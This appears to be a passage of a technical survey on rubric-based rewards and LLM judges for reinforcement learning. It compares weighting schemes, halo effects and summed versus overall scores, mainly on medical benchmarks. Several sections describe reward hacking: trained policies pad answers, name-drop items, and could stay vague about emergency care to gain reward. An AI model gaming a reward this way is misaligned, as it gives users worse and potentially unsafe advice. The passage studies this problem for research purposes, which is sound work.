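A rubric can influence verdicts too much as well as too little. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a small classifier was given only the text of each HealthBench criterion, without the conversation or the answer, and predicted whether the judge would mark it as met. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.80 to 0.88. Always guessing the same verdict would give 0.50.

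A classifier could partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most medical answers advise seeing a doctor, but few name the correct starting dose of a second-choice drug.

The tests with reversed criteria, described earlier, are more worrying. Reversing a criterion changed the verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. For Gemma's answers, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as not met 82.4% of the time, and both as met only 0.8% of the time. This could result from a poor overall impression of the answers or from a tendency to mark criteria as not met by default.

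Changing the answer worked little better. The researchers had a model write one answer that met a criterion and another that violated it. The judge distinguished the two correctly in 37.7% of 493 such pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, and another small model wrote the test material, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, a small, cheap judge may not respond to a rubric's content as strongly as recent Claude models do.

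### Changing the numbers but not their meaning

Scores can also change when the meaning of the rubric does not. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of rating scales, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and left the descriptions of each level alone. They converted each reversed score s back to the usual direction as 6 − s. Since judges also vary between identical runs, the researchers measured how much more often scores changed after the reversal:

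$$\Delta = A_{\text{rerun}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave 97.7% of answers the same score as in its first run when the rubric was unchanged, but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 was less consistent with an unchanged rubric, at 86.2%, but reversing the scale had a smaller effect, lowering the rate to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the gap between the two rates exceeded two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations.

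For six of the seven judges, reversing the scale changed scores least for a summary's consistency with its source and most for its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a text, though they note exceptions on another benchmark. Reversed scales are unusual, so some of the changes may be errors in which the judge treated 1 as the worst mark instead of the best.

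Yes-or-no verdicts have no numbered levels to reverse, so this problem applies more to single overall scores, especially on long scales. On a benchmark with a ten-point scale, reversing the levels lowered Gemma's agreement with its earlier scores by 33 percentage points more than an identical rerun did.

The wording and order of the criteria can also affect the score. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) paraphrased rubrics and reversed the order of their criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Results changed more for methods that used the rubric's text directly than for a method that first converted it into a fixed specification and then adjusted the final scores.

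### Clarifying an ambiguous rubric

If judges disagree because a rubric is ambiguous, clearer wording should reduce the disagreement. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three companies apply the same rubrics. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. The procedure used no human ratings.

On the SummEval news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's α) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other criteria produced almost no gain, so the choice of criteria mattered. The judges' agreement with experts showed no detectable change (estimated difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

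Rewriting an ambiguous criterion can give it the wrong meaning. Suppose a criterion says a summary should be "complete", and some judges think this means covering every event while others think it means covering every important event. An editor that picks the first reading will make the judges agree even if the experts meant the second, so judge agreement alone can't reveal the mistake.

Giving model judges more information can bring their scores closer to human scores, but not reliably. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave judges more context and three example essays with high, medium and low scores. On one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.55 to 0.51.

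### Does each verdict rest on its own criterion?

The security experiment shows that changing a rubric's content can change scores by very large amounts. It is weaker evidence that the judge bases each verdict on evidence for that criterion. A judge could use the whole rubric to form an idea of a good report, then pass or fail each report by how well it fits that idea, and its scores would also change greatly with a new rubric. Pass rates can't rule this out, because they were almost the same in the list version as in the paragraph version, where the judge gave no criterion verdicts.

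The verdicts on individual criteria are more informative. For the payroll system, Asgari and colleagues, who also use Shapley values to divide responsibility for failures among criteria, list which of the six hand-written criteria each flawed report failed:

| Flaw in the report | Criteria failed |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the missing logging | Reports the missing logging |
| Invents a second exposed folder | Claims no exposure that doesn't exist |
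| Describes an attack that the inventory doesn't support | Claims no unsupported attack |
| Places the payroll files in the wrong storage account | Identifies the payroll exposure; names the right account; claims no exposure that doesn't exist; treats the public website files as harmless |

In the first three rows, one flaw led to one failed criterion, so the judge did not simply pass or fail whole reports. Other criteria on the list also had little influence. Putting the same criterion in a shorter or longer list changed between 2.1% and 3.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed between identical runs. The Qwen3 judges described earlier showed far more interference between criteria.

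The last row may show a halo effect. The reports with the wrong account, the invented folder and the unsupported attack all don't mention the public website files, but the judge failed only the one with the wrong account on that criterion. It may have marked that report down because of the serious error elsewhere in it, though a single verdict could also be chance.

*Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of internal activity in 25 open-weight models that graded essays, gives another reason for caution. For each criterion, the researchers found a corresponding direction in each model's activity and pushed the activity along it. For all four criteria that the method could measure reliably, this changed scores generally. If the criteria were independent inside the model, it should mainly have changed the score on the chosen criterion. However, these were base models, which are not trained to follow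 instructions, and the pattern may partly reflect a halo effect in the human ratings used for comparison.

A judge can even find the right evidence and then give a verdict that contradicts it. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Han and Kim had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge an answer made up entirely of such questions. The judge wrote that the answer should fail because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. A summed score would have given the answer full credit for that criterion.

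## Which criteria move a summed reward?

Even when every verdict is correct, a criterion's weight doesn't show how much it affects training. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, so a criterion matters only if some of those answers meet it and others don't. *CompoWorld* (2026) writes the advantage as a sum over criteria, which makes this visible:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j (z_{ij} - p_j)}{\sigma_R \sum_j w_j}$$

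Here z_ij is the verdict on criterion j for answer i, p_j is the share of the group's answers that meet the criterion, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards. If all or none of the answers meet criterion j, z_ij equals p_j for every answer, so the criterion adds nothing to any advantage, whatever its weight.

Suppose the policy in the emergency example writes eight answers, and none tells the user to seek emergency care:

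| Answers | A (weight 5) | B (weight 3) | C (weight 2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Not met | Met | Met | 0.5 | +1.39 |
| 3 and 4 | Not met | Met | Not met | 0.3 | +0.28 |
| 5 and 6 | Not met | Not met | Met | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| 7 and 8 | Not met | Not met | Not met | 0 | −1.39 |

A developer might respond by raising the weight of A from 5 to 10. All the rewards would shrink by a third, but so would their standard deviation, so the advantages would stay the same.

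A better measure of a criterion's influence is its share of the variance in the reward:

$$s_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_l w_l} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The covariance measures how much the verdict and the reward rise and fall together across the group. The shares of all the criteria add up to 100%. In the example, the variance of the reward is 0.0325. B's share is 0.3 × 0.075 / 0.0325, or about 69%, and C's is 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.0325, or about 31%. A's share is 0%, although A has half the stated weight.

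Criterion A's weight starts to matter once one answer meets the criterion. If answer 8 recommended emergency care, A's share would rise to 41%, while B's would be 46% and C's 13%.

### How often all the answers get the same verdict

Often, all the answers pass a criterion or all fail it. *RuACT* (2026) recorded such unanimous verdicts for 61% of criteria during medical training of the small model Qwen3-4B. All the answers failed 25% of the criteria and all passed 36%. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found unanimous verdicts for between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy.

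*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined two models' answers to 1,300 prompts before any training. Verdicts were unanimous on about half of the criteria, including about half of those with the highest weights. The human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied.

Their remedy multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor that grows, within upper and lower limits, with the spread of that criterion's recent verdicts. The total weight of each category of criteria, such as completeness, stays fixed. Policies trained this way won 24 of 30 comparisons with policies trained on other rewards, and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. A separate judge model scored the policies, so these results show gains in rubric scores, not in agreement with people.

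*MetaRubric*, *CompoWorld* and *Focal Reward* (2026) shift weight towards criteria that the policy has not yet mastered. This can help when some answers meet a criterion. In the example, A would get more weight but still have no influence.

*RuACT* therefore uses such criteria for teaching. Writing a criterion into the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1% to 91%, so the model could meet these criteria but rarely did unprompted. In training, a copy of the policy sees up to three failed criteria, and the policy learns to imitate the copy's word choices without seeing the criteria itself. When all the answers pass a criterion, the method splits it into finer ones that share its weight. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1% on four benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 56.5% with ordinary GRPO and 57.3% with reweighting.

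### How halo changes the shares

Variance shares describe the verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose answers 1 to 4, which name the warning signs, are also the most polished, and the polish affects the judge's other verdicts:

| How the judge decides | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every criterion correctly | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Judges A and B correctly, but passes C whenever it passes B | 0% | 60% | 40% |
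| Judges B correctly, but passes A and C whenever it passes B | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In the second row, C's share rises even though its verdicts no longer depend on plain language. Deleting C from the rubric wouldn't change any of the advantages, because its verdicts duplicate B's.

In the third row, the shares equal the stated weights, so the rubric seems to work as its author intended, even though no answer contains the emergency advice. Changing the weights can't correct this, because three identical verdicts have the same weighted average whatever the weights are.

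Like the correlations discussed earlier, variance shares can't distinguish halo from accurate verdicts that happen to coincide.

### Weights based on importance

Many developers weight all criteria equally, so minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that equal weights also give a policy more incentive to meet easy criteria than hard ones.

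Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the importance of two criteria at a time, in both orders. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should weigh α times as much as the other. Otherwise, the two should weigh the same. With α = 2 and the judgments that A matters more than B and C, and B more than C, the ratios form a matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

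The principal eigenvector of M is a standard way to turn such ratios into one set of weights. Here it gives 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, nearly the same proportions as the weights of 5, 3 and 2 in the example. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them.

On six benchmarks of paired answers, these weights matched the preference labels 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking a model directly for numerical weights changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, which may inflate their results. All three models they trained with their weights also beat the equally weighted versions on every measure. For example, Qwen3-4B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 74.5% to 76.5%.

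These weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so they don't change when verdicts are unanimous or mistaken. The strongest of the alternatives Yang and colleagues tested gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts correlate. It reduces double counting whether overlapping criteria or halo caused the correlation, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

### Weights based on the judge's certainty

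A noisy judge can make a criterion look informative. If it passes A for a random half of the answers, the verdicts vary as much as they possibly can and carry no information. A method that favours varied verdicts would then raise A's weight. *RAR^2* (2026) separates the two sources of variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]$$

Here q is the probability that the judge passes a particular answer. The first term comes from stable differences between answers and the second from noise. A single verdict per answer can't separate them, so the method judges every criterion five times. It generally keeps a criterion in the reward only if stable differences are likely to explain at least half of the variance in the averaged verdicts.

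More than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training on HealthBench. Filtering them out raised the average scores of two policies by 3.1 and 3.7 points, compared with keeping every criterion and averaging the same five verdicts. It also raised the training signal's agreement with human experts by at least 11 percentage points, to above 95%. Stability alone would be a poor goal, because removing randomness from the judge's output made its verdicts steadier but lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15%.

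Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, instead reduce the weight of uncertain verdicts. They put each criterion to the judge in six paraphrased prompts and take the majority verdict. The disagreement, s, is the share of prompts that produced the other verdict. The method compares s with about 2,000 labelled judgments, for which s_i is the share of prompts that produced the wrong verdict:

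$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{N + 1}$$

When all six prompts agree, s is 0 and the weight is 1. When two disagree with the majority, s is 1/3. If the number of labelled judgments, N, is 2,000 and 300 of them have an s_i of at least 1/3, the weight is then about 0.15. This technique, called conformal calibration, limits how often a correct verdict gets a very low weight, provided that new answers resemble the labelled ones. Training changes the answers, so the guarantee may fail during training, when a developer needs it.

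The method matched human preferences more often than any alternative with all three judges on all five benchmarks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on ResearchQA, equal weights gave an accuracy of 63.3%, and the method raised it to 69.8%. The method also improved the trained policies, raising Qwen3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 61.9% to 76.5%.

The formula sets the weights separately for each answer and then scales them to add up to 1, so a failure lowers the score less when the judge is unsure about it. An answer that clearly fails A but meets B and C scores 2/3, or 0.67. If its advice is vague enough that the judge passes it on A under two of the six prompts, it scores 2/2.15, or 0.93. A policy could therefore raise its reward by being vague about emergency care.

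Neither method removes a consistent halo effect. If a response wrongly gets credit for A on every repetition and under every paraphrase because it is polished, the verdict looks reliable under both methods.

### Unequal reward gains

A judge may also distinguish good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as its average score for answers that truly meet it minus its average score for answers that don't:

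$$\Delta_j = \mathrm{E}[D_j \mid Y_j = 1] - \mathrm{E}[D_j \mid Y_j = 0]$$

D_j is the judge's score on criterion j, and Y_j is the correct verdict. The criterion's effective weight is w_jΔ_j, where w_j is its weight in the rubric and Δ_j is the difference in average D_j between answers that meet the criterion, according to Y_j, and answers that don't. Suppose A has a weight of 5, and the judge passes it for 90% of the answers that meet it and 60% of those that don't, perhaps because of a halo effect. Then Δ_A is 0.3 and A's effective weight is 1.5, half that of a perfectly judged B with a weight of 3.

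Rescaling scores to give every criterion the same gain made rankings worse in an experiment by Fan and colleagues. Their judge's scores measure how much more probable "yes" is than "no", and they used the correct labels to rescale them. For Mistral-7B, the share of groups with every answer in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their random errors.

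Their alternative limits extreme scores. It sorts all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. The improvement was clearer in the trained policy, with Mistral-7B averaging 52.2 on a writing benchmark over three training runs, compared with 45.8 when trained on the original scores.

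Fan and colleagues also found that ranking answers with a benchmark's own importance weights was less accurate than using equal weights in four of ten settings and equally accurate in two. They conclude that stated importance is an unreliable weight. But they define the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer meets, so the test favours equal weights.

### Item response theory

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a model from educational testing, which treats criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty. The probability that answer i meets criterion j is

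$$P(z_{ij} = 1) = \Phi\left(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\right)$$

where θ_i is the answer's overall quality, b_j is the criterion's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the most probable value of θ_i given all the verdicts and a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around 0.

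This reward can distinguish answers that tie under a weighted sum, but it ignores the stated weights. Suppose A, B and C have difficulties of 1, 0 and −1, equal discrimination of 1, and a prior variance of 1. The answer that meets only A and the answer that meets B and C both earned 0.5 under the weighted sum. Under this reward they get about −0.25 and +0.34, so the answer without the emergency advice scores higher, even though the developer gave A a weight of 5.

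The benefits for trained policies are mixed. With Qwen3.5-4B, the trained policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run. The gain in stability is clearer. When the judge scored the same answers again, the share of pairs that stayed separated and in the same order was 5.4 points higher than with the weighted sum. The model can also select the most informative criteria to judge. A policy trained with half of the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO and the full rubric. These tests don't measure agreement with human labels.

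Halo is a particular problem for this approach because it treats all the criteria as reflecting one underlying quality. Verdicts that rise and fall together count as evidence of that quality, even if the judge's overall impression produced them. Yazdani and colleagues added artificial errors to the verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with those from error-free verdicts. Their method did better than a plain average when the errors affected only some of the criteria, but worse when the judge's leniency depended on the length of the answer, which resembles a halo effect.

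## Does a summed score or a single overall score train better models?

The methods in the previous section change how much each criterion counts, but code still combines the verdicts. To give a single overall score, the judge combines the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches, and training on the single score produced the better medical model, even though their medical test adds up verdicts on separate criteria.

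They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, for 300 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the summed score, essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.8. Two language models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, each wrote a set of rubrics. The tests were 1,000 HealthBench conversations and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The July 2025 results were:

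| Reward in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| Single score, no rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Single score, reference answer instead of a rubric | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Summed score, four generic criteria | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Summed score, o3-mini's rubrics | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Summed score, GPT-4o's rubrics | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Single score, o3-mini's rubrics | 0.311 | 0.386 |
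| Single score, GPT-4o's rubrics | 0.319 | 0.366 |

The judge's overall score trained a better medical model than either set of summed prompt-specific rubrics when the judge saw the rubric, but a worse one when it didn't. Showing the judge a rubric added 0.06 to 0.07 to the HealthBench result, while replacing the sum with a single score added 0.02 with GPT-4o's rubrics and 0.05 with o3-mini's. Scale AI, where the researchers work, concluded that it is better to trust a capable judge's understanding than a simple formula. The results support only the narrower claim that a judge given the criteria combined them better than one untuned set of weights did.

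Much of the rubrics' value may come from the reference answers given to o3-mini and GPT-4o, which wrote the rubrics. A judge with the reference answer and no rubric did about as well as one with a rubric, which fits Lin's finding on exam grading. The benefit of a rubric also varied with the judge. In another experiment, giving the single-score judge a rubric raised the HealthBench result by 0.047 when the judge was Qwen-7B, but by only 0.001 when it was Qwen-14B. The GPQA differences are hard to interpret because scores from repeated tests of one policy had a standard deviation of up to 0.05.

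Labeling criteria by importance made little difference to models trained on a single overall score. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from the rubrics, the trained model scored 0.376, compared with 0.372 when the labels were included. The judge may not have used the labels, or it may have inferred each criterion's importance without them.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

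A HealthBench score rises as an answer covers more of the listed points, even if the answer becomes less useful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore measured both rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria assess whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

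The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward, using medical rubrics of about 30 criteria. Besides the summed score and the single overall score, they tested two rewards based on sorting the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. One version keeps the criteria word for word. The other, the study's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

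| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed score | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Single overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Training on the summed score raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. In a repeat of the training, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. In one test conversation, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

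The single overall score recovered as much appropriateness as ProRubric, without any regrouping. With the larger Qwen3-8B it did slightly better, at 47.6 compared with 45.8 for ProRubric. The sum reached 29.5, and the untrained model 62.5. ProRubric shows a developer which group failed, but not which criterion within it. Its scores could also be subject to a halo effect, because the prompt for writing the groups requires ones that a judge can assess only by reading the whole answer "holistically".

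A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures. It agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on complex answers. GPT-5.6 Luna gave much lower scores, but the main result held, with 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the model trained on the sum and 21.6 for the one trained on the single score. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek chose the untrained model over the one trained on the sum in about two thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, and Luna did so in 94%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same reversal but attributes it to gaps in the rubrics.

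### Why a sum favours easy criteria

Under a weighted sum, criteria compensate for one another, so an answer can make up for a missing emergency referral by meeting easier criteria. The incentive follows from the formula. If p_j is the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion j, the expected reward and the gain from raising one of these probabilities are

$$\mathrm{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

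In a summed score, meeting a criterion raises the score by that criterion's share of the total weight, no matter how hard it is to meet or what else the answer contains. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while adding a reminder to drink water takes almost none. If both have the same weight, the model will learn to add the reminder before it learns to recognize the emergency.

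Now suppose that the criteria in group k must all hold. If the policy meets each one independently of the others, and W_k is the group's total weight, the gain becomes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Improving one criterion now helps only as often as the rest of its group holds. Suppose the policy in the emergency example rarely recommends emergency care (A) but usually names warning signs (B) and uses plain language (C):

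| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the criterion | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain under the sum | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gain if all three form one group | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Improving A is worth 1.7 times as much as improving B under the sum, and 4.5 times as much in the group. A is worth more in the group because the policy usually meets B but rarely meets A, and A's weight of 5 has no effect there. If the policy usually recommended emergency care and rarely named warning signs, the gains for A and B in the group would swap.

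Large groups also give a weak policy little to learn from. If all three chances were 0.2, the gain for each criterion would be only 0.04. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, all the sampled answers received the same reward on about two thirds of the prompts. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5.

The derivation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge makes mistakes, the weight share must be multiplied by the reward gain that Fan and colleagues defined, so the policy receives less reward for improving on criteria the judge assesses poorly.

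Grouping also doesn't stop high scores in some groups from making up for a low score in another. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to recognize the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%.

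### Testing the incentive before training

The same study checked these incentives without training anything. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, on a scale of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Summed score | Single score | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
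| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The summed score rewarded name-dropping far more than the other methods did. It also did not penalize the unnecessary test, because no criterion prohibited one. The judge that gave a single score took off 4.5 points for the test, so in this case an overall impression improved the reward by filling a gap in the rubric.

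Under every method, removing the key advice lowered the score by only about one or two points, roughly as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A small drop is expected when about 30 criteria are summed, but the single overall score was hardly more sensitive. Its advantage in training probably comes from rewarding padding less, not from penalizing the loss of key advice more.

Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the summed reward by 22.7 points in medicine, more than lower-quality padding did. ProRubric also rewards such additions, which may be why its policy still wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

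### Length, weights and missing criteria

The researchers tested several other explanations for the loss of appropriateness, including the weights of the criteria. They tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized unnecessary tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than with the original weights.

To test whether length caused the low appropriateness scores, the researchers halved the limit on answer length during training. The policy's answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, but that goes too far because the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length. Every 4B policy trained by reinforcement learning that scored above 45 for appropriateness averaged fewer than 5,000 characters per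 answer. Still, length can't explain everything, because when the ProRubric policy and the one trained on the sum had to answer within the same 2,048-token limit, ProRubric's answers won 83% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner.

The policies trained with a KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, gave the shortest answers. The strongest penalty brought appropriateness back up to 49.3 for the policy trained on the sum and 53.6 for the ProRubric policy, but both scored only 28.4 for coverage, so they had learned little. With a milder penalty, the ProRubric policy balanced the two better, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. No policy trained by reinforcement learning matched the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness.

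A policy trained by imitation showed that even a small model can combine good coverage with appropriate answers. It learned from example answers published with the rubrics, each the best of six by rubric score. The policy scored 66.3 for appropriateness and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, although it did worse on medical exam questions. The rubrics worked well for picking the best of a few answers, but problems arose when a policy could search for whatever raised the score. The published answers may also be better than those a 4B model would find by itself.

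Gaps in the rubric explain part of the loss too. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This changed appropriateness as follows:

| Reward in training | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Single overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

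Adding the criterion to the sum raised the result by 8.2 points, and switching to a single score raised it by 10.7. Doing both raised it by 18.1 points, almost the total of the two separate gains. Compensation and missing criteria therefore look like largely separate problems, and a developer can work on both. However, the added criterion resembles the physicians' criteria, so some of the improvement may come from training on something close to the test.

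The summed reward in this study also came from judging all the criteria in a single call. Judging each criterion in its own call might have given less credit for bare mentions, but the researchers didn't try it.

### Where the sum does better

To compare subjects, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer dealt with the main request first and avoided repetition. The first two columns show the change from the untrained Qwen3-4B after training, averaged over three runs:

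| Subject | Summed score | ProRubric | Lead of the single score over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | Not measured |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 5.1 to 5.9 |
| Creative and other writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 7.6 (one run) |

In science, the single score recovered little of the loss. The science rubrics were short, averaging 7.5 criteria, and many criteria required a real derivation. Naming an item left the summed reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers, so another scoring method had less name-dropping to prevent. The researchers also suspect that a judge struggles to weigh several demanding requirements in one score.

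It isn't even clear that training on the sum made the science answers worse. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the sum-trained policy's answers in almost every pair with a clear winner, while Luna preferred the untrained model's in 90%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges valued those qualities differently. On ResearchQA, where users want broad coverage of the literature, training on the sum scored higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

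Two other studies show that the best reward depends on the task. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning problems and got its best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, with a summed rubric. An overall rating was noisier, and a reward for the correct final answer alone was too often zero. For following instructions, *AdvancedIF* (2025) found that a reward given only when an answer meets every criterion worked best, with a score of 58.1. Rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mix of the two rewards gave 55.7. The strict reward matches how instruction following is usually tested, since most tests require an answer to satisfy every instruction.

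The medical policies compared so far in this section had at most eight billion parameters. The team behind *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), at the South Korean company NAVER, compared the two rewards on a medical model with 31 billion. They tested it on a difficult subset of HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, which contains conversations with clinicians:

| Reward in training | Hard | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional | Professional, adjusted for length |
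|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Single overall score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

The policy trained on summed scores did better on the ordinary scores but worse once the team adjusted for length. It met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for the policy trained on a single overall score, but its answers were about twice as long. The team suggests that a judge stops raising its overall score once further details no longer change its assessment, whereas a sum rewards every remaining criterion. The team chose the single score for its model.

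The choice between a summed and an overall score depends heavily on the length adjustment, which lowers the summed-score model's result on the hard subset by 52 points. HealthBench Professional's designers defined the adjustment for that benchmark, and it may be too harsh for the other one. The team also trained most configurations only once, though gaps this large are unlikely to be chance.

### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

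A sum can also give points for a criterion that makes sense only if another one is met, even when that other one is not. In the sodium bicarbonate example, an answer could recommend the full dose and still earn the 4 points for explaining why a partial dose is safer. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term false credit propagation for rewards or penalties that count even though the condition they depend on does not hold.

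Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of which criteria depend on which, once for each rubric. During training, it reduces the judge's score for a criterion when a prerequisite probably fails:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \left( q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \right)$$

Here p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, between 0 and 1, and q_i is the adjusted score. Pa(i) is the set of criteria on which i depends. The factor λ sets how much credit remains if a prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the prerequisite determines whether i applies. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p.

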